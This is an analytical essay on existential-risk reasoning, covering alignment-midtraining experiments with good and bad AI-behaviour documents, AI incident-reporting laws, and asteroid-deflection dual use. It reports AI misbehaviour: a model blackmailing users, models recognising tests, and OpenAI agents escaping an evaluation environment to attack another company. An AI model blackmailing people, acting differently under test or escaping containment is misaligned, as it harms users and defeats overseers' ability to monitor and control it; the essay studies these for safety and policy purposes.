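OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes three versions of the model, one trained with good text, one with bad text and one with neither. OpenAI then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but gave them no safety training. On multiple-choice questions the versions ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic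 tests the differences mostly vanished. In conversation, the versions with good and bad text did about equally well, and both did at least as well as the version with neither. When the versions carried out tasks as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on any text about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, and so make good behaviour easier to learn later. If so, Morbus's grantees could be helping no matter what they write.

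In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily later training can override what a model has learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatches trading ships, and gave some models documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter and others documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) instead showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13%. The models in this comparison still endorsed the charter when asked.

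It also worked in the other direction, but less strongly. The profit models chose profit 92% of the time at first, and 46% of the time after 164 examples favouring the charter. So Morbus can't rely on documents to plant a lasting motive, and nor can a company that hopes good stories will make up for mistakes in its post-training.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, whereas Anthropic trained on its documents and then used reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. Baines and colleagues found that documents help most when later training has the same aim. The kind of document may also matter. Tice and colleagues tried fiction with a kindly AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a loyal AI companion, but it had much less effect than documents about AI facing high-stakes choices. Anthropic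 got good results from gentle stories, but it used a larger model and included the constitution documents.

The asymmetry has more to do with who controls the training than with evil being a weaker influence than good. When Tice and colleagues added the text at the very end, the bad kind raised misaligned answers to the article questions by 29 points and the good kind lowered them by 44, a much smaller relative gap than 6 against 36. A company can choose the documents, put them where they work best, reinforce them with later training, and test the result, while Morbus can only pay people to write and hope their text has an effect. Any company that spots the problem can undo his work, and it has a commercial reason to do so because few customers want an assistant that blackmails them.

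Morbus's money may even help to pay for a remedy. Tice and colleagues produced their test questions by giving an AI texts such as *AI 2027*, and then generated the good documents from those questions. Without the warnings, they would have known far less about what good behaviour in a crisis looks like. This is one reason why silencing the advocates, the most literal reverse of Morbus's plan, would be a poor remedy. The opposite of the worst plan need not be the best plan, and in this case filtering out text about AI did much less good than adding better text.

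### A problem for the people who train the models

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did much to draw attention to self-fulfilling misalignment with an essay in 2025. In it, he tells readers to "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He told Transformer the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical", but that he thought the mechanism was probably real and would matter a great deal if confirmed. He doesn't think people who are pessimistic about AI should stop saying so, and he doubts their silence would make a noticeable difference among trillions of training tokens.

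Turner added the notice at the request of Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project, who expected people to use the idea to attack anyone who warns about AI. Turner was reluctant at first. He thinks whether people should have produced the text at all is an empirical question. If the effect turned out to be strong and most developers did nothing about it, public discussion would do some harm. His answer therefore depends on developers taking the problem seriously, which is reasonable to expect of a company that runs experiments on it, but less so of a small developer that trains on whatever it can scrape.

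Developers can filter out stories about AI villains, label them as bad examples during pretraining so that the model learns to set them apart, or add better stories. Filtering gives weaker results and has other drawbacks. A model that knows nothing about how AI goes wrong would be a poor assistant for alignment researchers, and it may come across the missing material anyway once it has internet access.

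AI Futures Project also thinks the remedy is to clean the data, since nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing AI. It argues that post-training shapes a model far more than pretraining does. Claude, for instance, seems to share its maker's interest in animal welfare, though most internet text doesn't reflect that interest. The group has a stake in this because it writes frightening scenarios for a living, but its argument about the sixth condition is hard to dismiss. One more story adds almost nothing to what a model learns about AI, and it might do a lot of good if it gets people thinking about the danger. If that is right, Morbus's plan would lower the risk he wants to raise.

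Writing about how researchers test and monitor AI, which Morbus doesn't fund, does deserve more caution, because it can make a model trained on it harder to catch misbehaving. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested less than 10% of the time in some evaluations, while its successor, Sonnet 4.5, explicitly mentioned it more than 80% of the time, probably because it had seen similar tests in training. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, favours filtering discussions of security measures out of training data, so that a misaligned AI would have to work out for itself how to get around them and might slip up noticeably. Researchers could still publish these discussions, since companies can keep them away from their models.

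### Giving people ideas

Morbus is surprised that nobody has noticed his plan and neutralised it. lsusr's story gives readers a chance to do so, but it also describes the plan to anyone who might want to carry it out. Every exercise of this kind has the same drawback, because a list of ways to increase existential risk is useful to people trying to reduce it but might also help someone who wants to increase it.

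How much this matters depends on who gains more from the details. With Morbus's plan, defenders clearly gain more, because the plan is slow, expensive and probably ineffective, while a developer who hears about it can test for the effect and change the training text. Tice and colleagues considered this before publishing and concluded that the harmful effect was modest compared with the beneficial one. They also released their synthetic documents, including the bad ones. This allowed OpenAI to repeat the experiment on a larger model, where it found that the effect faded. A description of the documents alone might not have made that possible. The release also gives careless developers access to a large collection of stories about misbehaving AI, but developers can easily exclude a known collection from their training text.

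A method for making a disease more dangerous is different because someone can use it quickly and in secret, while a defence may take years. A government planning for pandemics can also do most of its work without knowing the method. In such cases it is better to state the weakness in general terms ("someone could order dangerous genetic material from a company that doesn't check its customers") and give the particulars only to those who can fix it. Answering the inverted question only requires enough detail to show which safeguard would fail.

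### Seeing villains everywhere

Besides helping people who do want a catastrophe, the thought experiment can lead to false suspicion of others. It asks whether someone who wanted a catastrophe would support a plan, and it is easy to go from that question to suspecting the plan's actual supporters.

When Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text, Elon Musk replied, "So it was Yud's fault?" He meant Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent years warning that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. Musk then added, "Maybe me too". *Self-fulfilling misalignment?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, took Anthropic's statement as a reason to value a positive outlook and avoid spreading negative emotion. Neither Musk nor the post accused the advocates of wanting the harm, but both went further than the evidence, which hadn't shown that warnings caused the blackmail.

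*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* objects that such talk pressures critics to keep quiet and shifts responsibility onto them. Most of the novelists and researchers concerned had no idea anyone would train an AI on their work. A company that knew such text was dangerous and trained on it anyway would be responsible for what followed. But the essay applies a milder form of this pressure itself when it calls the theory "all too convenient" for an AI company and urges readers to be sceptical of the motives behind it. A commenter offers the more mundane explanation that Anthropic's researchers occasionally mention the theory because they believe it.

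Suspicion of this kind is hard to refute, because the story treats even generosity as evidence of guilt. One reader wrote a sequel in which Morbus is a double agent who has spent years posing as a villain to steer the organisation's money to people who might save humanity. The grants, the grantees and the official explanation are the same as in the original, so nobody could tell from the accounts whether Morbus was a villain or a double agent.

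Funding AI safety advocacy is weak evidence that a donor secretly wants a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that one in 10,000 donors to AI causes is a villain who wants a catastrophe, and that a villain has a 10% chance of funding advocacy, compared with 1% for a sincere donor. Out of 10,000 donors, about 100 sincere ones would fund advocacy, and there would be a 10% chance that the one villain did too. About one in 1,000 of those who fund advocacy would therefore be a villain. The share would be lower if the plan appealed less to villains, and the experiments suggest that a well-informed villain would spend the money on something else.

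## Drafting a law on AI incident reports as an opponent of safety would

An incident-reporting law requires companies to tell a public authority when one of their systems does something dangerous. The authority can then investigate, warn others or propose new rules. Hardly anyone objects to this in principle, so someone who wanted more existential risk would do better to help write the law and weaken its definitions, which few people read, than to attack it openly.

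Laws on AI incident reports are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the European Union had them for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own, as has Illinois, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

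1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
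3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four-part definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

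The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents". The definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act sets no fixed reporting deadline for these companies, but the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) does. The Act also has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in July 2026 postponed the obligations for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

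| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
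| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Can the public see it? | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
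| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Both states also require a warning to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

An opponent's version would look at least as strict as these, perhaps with a one-day deadline and an enormous fine. But companies would only have to report disasters that had already happened, and only if they noticed them. Anything they admitted could be used to punish them. The authority would keep the reports secret, or receive so many that nobody read them.

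### Waiting for somebody to get hurt

The definition of an incident would be the opponent's best opportunity, because a company has no duty to report anything outside it. A real case has already tested California's definition. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents during an internal evaluation (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The agents ran on two models, one of them powerful and unreleased. The agents had escaped their test environment and attacked another company without anyone telling them to.

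Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Nobody died or got hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth category could have applied. That category requires the model to have deceived its developer, but a model can escape through a hole in its test environment without deceiving anyone.

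The gap is even plainer when weights are stolen. If a criminal group copies a frontier model's weights and does nothing with them for a year, neither American law requires a report until somebody is injured, even though the developer knows about the theft and can't undo it. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has its own definition of a critical safety incident, which also covers weight thefts that result in damage to property or loss of it, so the drafters evidently considered other kinds of harm. The definition that governs reports leaves out property harm.

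Omitting near misses matters because dangerous events are usually much more common than disasters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models escape from their developers' control 20 times a year and that one escape in 100 injures somebody. An authority that hears only about injuries can expect 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 reports a year, or one every five years, which is too few to spot a trend. Requiring reports only after harm is useless for an existential catastrophe, since nobody could file one afterwards.

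SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A summary could mention an escape during testing, but this provision doesn't require developers to report events, and they decide what to assess.

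The European rules are better on stolen weights. Under the code's ninth commitment, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This explicitly includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. However, the commitment requires signatories to share data about near misses only when they report a serious incident to which the near misses seem connected.

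People disagree about whether the European rules cover an escape like OpenAI's. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and lawyers are unsure what this means for a model that breaks out of a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that even OpenAI had to. An opponent of safety would welcome the exemption if it covers escapes, because the most capable models, whose behaviour people know least about, spend months inside the company before release.

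### Making it costly to look

An opponent would also want companies to be better off not knowing about their own incidents. None of the three laws fines a company simply because an incident happened. California and New York fine companies for failing to report, failing to publish or send required documents, making misleading statements, and breaking the safety framework that each large developer must write for itself. But a report may well reveal that the company broke its framework, and neither law prevents the state from using it as evidence.

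Suppose two companies are equally careless, but one searches its records, finds that a model has been deceiving its monitors, and reports it, while the other never searches. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so the second company has nothing to report. It could still break the law, because a large developer must describe in its framework how it identifies incidents and then comply with that framework, but it can promise very little there. New York's deadline also starts when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to avoid concluding that there was an incident, but doesn't require it to look for one. Companies that sign the European code agree to look for incidents in sources that include police reports, social media and research papers.

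Penalties for concealment are also weak in the United States. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. If a company thinks there is a one in ten chance that the state will find out, even the maximum fine of $1 million has an expected cost of only $100,000. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine under the law if they don't. A new company with billions from investors and no revenue yet could train the world's most powerful model and still be in this group. The RAISE Act has the same gap.

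### What pilots and controllers admit

Aviation has decades of experience getting people to admit dangerous mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

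In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before passing the reports on. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoids a fine or suspension, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

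Denmark comes closer to a before-and-after test. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes risked punishment and exposure in the newspapers. Parliament then made reports compulsory and confidential, and exempted those who filed them from punishment except in serious cases such as gross negligence. Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, says reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the law's first year.

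Controllers can't suddenly have made 60 times as many mistakes, so almost all of the increase must have come from a greater willingness to report. This shows that an authority can be unaware of nearly everything people would tell it under different rules, so a low number of reports isn't evidence that little is going wrong. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer. Parliament also changed several things at once, and the figures don't show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new obligation or the confidentiality.

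The lesson doesn't carry over directly to AI, because the Danish law protects the individual who made the mistake, whereas the AI laws place the duty to report on a company, which has lawyers, investors and a share of the blame. The nearest equivalent of a controller is the engineer who notices that a model has misbehaved. California's new whistleblower rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while making a model run faster would have to rely on an older, more general provision that protects people who report violations of law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees who qualify. New York legislators dropped the whistleblower protections altogether, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes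 AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Companies get less protection than Danish controllers. The European Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, but that is not a promise to waive a fine. An opponent of safety would also be happy to draft a clause giving immunity to any company that reports, and would make it as broad as possible, so that a company could take whatever risks it liked and then file a form. The exceptions in the aviation rules exist to prevent this. A sensible version for AI would protect a company that promptly reports a near miss it didn't intend, and leave it fully liable for concealment and for harm.

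### Reports that nobody reads

An opponent who failed to keep incidents out of the reports could still try to keep the reports away from anyone who might use them. Both American laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the AI Office must keep the ones it receives confidential. But confidentiality can also serve safety. Aviation reports are confidential too, which is partly why people file them, and an AI incident report might describe a security flaw that the company hasn't yet fixed.

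NASA publishes reports with the identifying details removed and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. California's Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the list doesn't include other AI developers. They may have to wait for an annual summary in which the information is "anonymized and aggregated". Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a summary vague enough to hide which one had the incident may be too vague to help the others. A developer could then be unaware of a danger that another already knows about, as one airline was in 1974.

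New York's annual summaries do not start until 2028, but the RAISE Act allows the new office to consider further requirements, including plans for sharing information. The regulators could therefore close this gap without a new law.

Both states may let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule, if one exists that is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report the developer sends to the federal authorities, but California would not, so its emergency office might never learn of an incident. An opponent of safety with influence in Washington could exploit this by backing a federal rule that is strict on paper but that nobody enforces. California can withdraw its approval only if the rule stops meeting the law's conditions, and it is not obvious that lax enforcement would count as failing to meet them.

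The opposite tactic would be to demand too many reports. If a company had to report every wrong or offensive answer its chatbot gave, it could send in millions and bury the one that mattered. The American laws do not have this weakness, and their definitions are so narrow that officials may receive very few reports. Members of the public can also submit reports, so an opponent could send thousands of fake ones, but officials only have to review those from developers. This rule is a sensible defence against a flood of fake reports, but it also lets officials ignore a genuine warning from the public.

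The European definition carries more risk of overload. DLA Piper notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. A nervous company might report anything that could conceivably count as an indirect breach of fundamental rights. The code reduces the burden somewhat by requiring less detail for less severe incidents and letting a company combine similar incidents in one report. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* makes a different objection, that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents assumes a single system failing on a single occasion, and so overlooks harm that builds up as several AI systems interact.

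Adding near misses to the American definitions would bring in more reports, and there could eventually be too many to handle. Experience in aviation suggests that the volume is manageable. NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation reports a year, and its analysts screen them all but study only some in depth. An AI law could similarly require a few lines about each near miss and a full investigation of only the serious ones.

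### Would a supporter of safety write the same law?

A clause that an opponent would like may still be a good one, because a supporter might like it as well. The clearest example is confidentiality, which an opponent wants so that nobody learns from the reports and a supporter wants so that companies will be candid. They would disagree about whether the authority should warn other developers, so the provision on warnings is the one to examine.

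The narrow definition is harder to defend. A supporter could say that it keeps costs down, that it makes the duty clear, or that a broader law wouldn't have passed. The last argument has some force, because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Pho reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks choosing the narrower one was a mistake. So a supporter might have accepted the definition to get a law passed, but would have no reason to keep it once a better one became possible, while an opponent would fight to keep it.

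An opponent of safety would prefer no law to a weak one like SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and gives some employees a protected way to complain. But they would prefer SB 53 to a law that covered near misses. Real companies are harder to classify as opponents or supporters of safety. OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it a month after the Hugging Face attack became public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have sincerely changed its mind, wanted to look responsible, or wanted competitors bound by the same rules, so it is better to judge the amendments by what they would require than by who proposed them.

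If an escape or a theft injures nobody, neither New York's deadline nor California's ever starts, so the differences between their deadlines and fines matter little. Someone comparing the laws in the ordinary way would probably start with those differences and conclude that New York's law is much stricter. Thinking as an opponent of safety makes this gap easier to notice. It also helps identify who could exploit provisions that look like ordinary administrative details, such as the revenue threshold for fines and the federal substitute for state reports.

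But the exercise can't show how often companies will exploit the loopholes, or what the authorities will do with the reports they get. OpenAI told the public and the European regulators about its incident, even though it may not have had to. According to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office then found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and asked for more. So a regulator with a disputed mandate may still learn more than one with a clear mandate if it is more willing to ask questions. California's first annual summary is due from January 2027. If it contains no incidents, that could mean that nothing dangerous happened, that nobody looked, or that no incident had yet been dangerous enough to count.

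## Asteroid defences that could also be used to cause an impact

A machine for deflecting asteroids could add a danger that didn't exist before. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell, and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argued that anyone who can push an asteroid off a course towards the Earth can also push a harmless asteroid onto one. They gave this warning as a comet approached Jupiter and others called for a system to protect the Earth.

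Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* traces the idea to a 1964 book by Dandridge Cole and Donald Cox, but Sagan made it famous, partly through a story that Skeptic magazine retells. The people of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily, drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had protected them from their enemies, who then wiped them out.

### A small push, years ahead

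A tiny change of speed can make an asteroid on a collision course miss the Earth if it comes early enough. Ten years is about 316 million seconds, so an extra 2 centimetres per second adds up to about 6,300 km, roughly the radius of the Earth. The real effect is roughly three times as large, because a push along the direction of travel also changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the sun, putting it further ahead or behind with every orbit.

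However, the Earth's gravity pulls in objects that would otherwise narrowly miss. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper on towing asteroids with the gravity of a nearby spacecraft, gives the Earth an effective diameter of 27,600 km for the asteroid Apophis, more than twice its real diameter. With both corrections, an asteroid like Apophis heading for the centre of the Earth would need a change in velocity of about 1.5 centimetres per second (about a hundredth of walking pace) ten years ahead to miss, or 3 centimetres per second five years ahead.

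Far more asteroids pass near the Earth than hit it. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so a disc reaching out to the Moon has 60² = 3,600 times the area of the Earth's disc. Asteroids that cross the larger disc at random will therefore miss the Earth thousands of times for every hit, and someone able to push them hard enough could turn many of those misses into impacts.

Sagan and Ostro considered using nuclear explosions to move asteroids. A single explosion that changed an asteroid's velocity by more than about 1 metre per second would break it up, so they thought the only prudent method was to steer it with several smaller explosions, checking its path after each. They calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer one asteroid, 1991 OA, into the Earth in 2070. They thought such misuse would be harder than defence, but not by orders of magnitude.

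Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids at least a kilometre across whose orbits cross the Earth's, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one a century would come close enough to be turned into a weapon. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, estimated that there are about 830 near-Earth objects more than a kilometre wide. If the same proportion holds, about eight of these would come close enough each century, while the chance that one would hit the Earth in a century without human interference is about 1 in 6,400.

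Sagan and Ostro supported a telescope survey to find the large asteroids, at an estimated cost of $300 million, but wanted to put off building deflectors until somebody found an asteroid that was going to hit Earth. The survey would probably give decades of warning, and later technology would be cheaper and safer. Building deflectors early would give a future Hitler, or a careless technician, the means to cause an impact, in exchange for protection that nobody was likely to need for many thousands of years.

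### How rare misuse would have to be

The argument comes down to an inequality. Let *r* be the chance of a natural impact in some period, *e* the share of such impacts that the defence would avert, and *m* the chance of a misuse that succeeds. Without the defence, the risk is *r*. With it, the risk is

*r* × (1 − *e*) + *m*,

ignoring the minute chance of both kinds of impact in the same period. The defence therefore lowers the risk only if

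*m* < *r* × *e*.

Nesvorný and colleagues estimate that an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about every 640,000 years, so *r* is 100 ÷ 640,000, or 1 in 6,400 per century. Suppose the defence would avert 80% of these impacts, an invented and probably generous figure. Then *m* must be less than 1 in 8,000 per century.

That calculation uses the long-run average, which doesn't account for what astronomers have learned by tracking asteroids. They have tracked more than 95% of near-Earth asteroids this large, according to Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*. Citing the philosopher Toby Ord, Newberry puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at 1 in 5,000 per century before this work and 1 in 120,000 after it. The estimate fell without any asteroids being deflected, because astronomers found that the ones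 they had tracked were going to miss.

The survey greatly weakens the case for an early deflector because it leaves less risk for the deflector to remove. The last row of the table compares building a deflector now with building one only after finding a threat, assuming that the early start raises the share of impacts averted from 70% to 80%.

| Case | Natural risk per century | Share averted | Misuse must be rarer than |
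|---|---|---|---|
| Before the survey | 1 in 6,400 | 80% | 1 in 8,000 |
| After the survey | 1 in 120,000 | 80% | 1 in 150,000 |
| After the survey, compared with waiting | 1 in 120,000 | an extra 10% | 1 in 1.2 million |

These limits are strict. If there were a 1% chance per century that somebody with a deflector would try to cause an impact, such attempts would have to fail 1,499 times out of 1,500 to meet even the limit in the second row.

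The inequality also shows when to stop waiting and build a deflector. If astronomers find a large asteroid that is certain to hit Earth, *r* rises to 1, and a deflector that works 80% of the time is worth building unless the chance of misuse is above 80%.

Waiting to build a defence works only if the warning time is longer than the time it takes to build one. Long-period comets, which fall in from beyond the outermost planet, might give only a few months' warning. Newberry thinks comets may now pose about as much risk as the remaining asteroids. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged the problem but thought an adequate defence against such comets would cost more than the world could afford and would bring even less acceptable risks.

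Most of these impacts would be catastrophic but not existential. An object a kilometre or two across might kill a billion people or more, mostly through famine, and leave several billion alive. Newberry reserves "existential" for objects at least 10 km wide and assumes only that they have at least a 1% chance of causing extinction. After the survey, the risk of human extinction from an asteroid is around 1 in 150 million per century, so a defence could do almost nothing to reduce it further. Misusing a defence would also be harder with objects this large, because an asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass.

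*m* should include only the misuse that the programme makes possible. If other countries would build deflectors anyway, one more programme adds less to the danger, and might even reduce it by providing a way to push a misdirected asteroid away again.

Nobody has measured *m*. According to Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*, Sagan put the chance of needing a deflector in any 50-year period at about 1 in 10,000 and thought the chance of misuse was almost certainly higher. He based this on a judgement about human nature drawn from twentieth-century history, which critics have disputed on several grounds.

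### Why an asteroid makes a poor weapon

Founders Pledge, which advises donors, thinks Sagan overstated the danger. A large asteroid would devastate the attacker's allies as well as its enemies, and the climate effects could reach the attacker's own country. The asteroid would take months or years to arrive, by which time the dispute might be over. Astronomers could see it coming, and another country might deflect it. The attacker would also need a space programme and rare expertise. Anyone with those resources could make other weapons of mass destruction sooner and more cheaply, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would do better with a contagious disease. Founders Pledge quotes a 2002 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that asteroid weapons might be "of only academic interest" to countries that already have nuclear arsenals.

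This argument is convincing for governments that want to win wars. Sagan and Ostro were more worried about people who don't behave like that, and for such people the argument depends on cheaper weapons being available, which they usually are. But showing that misuse is unlikely isn't enough. To stay within the limit on *m*, its probability would have to be less than 1 in 150,000 per century, or 1 in 1.2 million, and no argument about motives can be that precise.

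There is also a dispute about aim. Founders Pledge points out that an attacker has to hit the Earth, while a defender can send the asteroid anywhere else. A defender who pushes twice as hard as intended therefore usually does no harm. If an asteroid would otherwise pass at the distance of the Moon, an attacker has to shift it by about 384,000 km and can be wrong by only about 7,000 km, so the push must be accurate to within about 2%.

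An attacker could make up for poor aim with later corrections, though. The herding that Sagan and Ostro recommended to a careful defender would allow this. A single crude push is less useful to an attacker, but it's also a less reliable defence. Founders Pledge mentions a ban on highly manoeuvrable deflection methods as an option for people who remain worried, although it doesn't think the problem deserves much money at present. It accepts that the risk may grow if people settle other parts of the solar system and move asteroids for mining, but thinks even this unlikely.

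The points about motive do not apply to accidents. Apophis will pass about 38,000 km from the Earth's centre in 2029, and scientists would like to send spacecraft to observe it. An asteroid that passes through one of the small regions near the Earth called keyholes will hit the Earth on a later orbit. *Precautionary Planetary Defence* (2021) warns that a failed mission that struck Apophis could create a future emergency of this kind. The paper suggests restrictions on missions to such asteroids, even if some science is lost. It also warns that private groups might launch their own missions for publicity.

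### What people have built

*The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (2023) recounts that in 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find and catalogue 90% of the kilometre-sized objects near the Earth. The first test of a deflector came on 26 September 2022, when NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid posed a threat. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken about 11 hours and 55 minutes, by about 32 minutes.

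The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft has since arrived to inspect the damage. *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a crater that spans one whole face of Dimorphos, which is now "tumbling wildly", and hundreds of boulders in orbit around the pair. Scientists had disagreed beforehand about whether the impact would leave a crater, change the asteroid's shape or do neither. An asteroid is a worse weapon when the results of hitting it are this hard to predict. Hera is supposed to make them easier to predict, which would help both defenders and attackers.

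*China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* (Sun, 2026) reports that China is considering its own test, probably on 2015 XF261, an asteroid about 30 metres wide. An observing spacecraft would arrive months before the impactor to study the asteroid. In simulations, a 580-kilogram impactor travelling at 9.3 km per second moved the asteroid by hundreds to thousands of kilometres within a year, without making it more dangerous to the Earth over the next century or so. The project is still a feasibility study, and the target could change. China also plans an early-warning network, with spacecraft that look for asteroids coming from the direction of the sun, which have long been hard to detect (Jones, 2026, *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids*).

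A rough calculation suggests that one impactor like the Chinese one could hardly cause or prevent a global catastrophe. Its momentum would be 580 kg × 9,300 m/s, or about 5.4 million kilogram-metres per second. Hitting a rocky asteroid a kilometre wide, with a mass of about 1.3 trillion kilograms, would change the asteroid's speed by about 0.004 millimetres per second. After ten years the asteroid would be about 4 km off its original course. Debris thrown off by the impact adds to the push, but even five times the effect would move the asteroid only 20 km, and the Earth is nearly 13,000 km wide. The calculation also suggests that Open Forum's *Planet wars*, written before DART's impact, was wrong to warn that success would demonstrate a destructive capability far beyond that of nuclear weapons.

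Practice has mostly followed the order that Sagan and Ostro recommended. Astronomers searched for threats first, and nobody keeps nuclear deflectors ready to launch. DART departs from a strict reading of their advice, because NASA tested a deflector before anyone had found a threat. But the method it tested has little potential for misuse, and some testing makes waiting safer, since an untested design might fail when needed.

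It is less clear whether the warning caused any of this. Astronomers had proposed the survey before Sagan and Ostro wrote, and telescopes are cheap. Treaties of 1963 and 1967 already banned nuclear weapons in space. Governments might have done the same things in the same order without the warning.

### Why this case is easier than most

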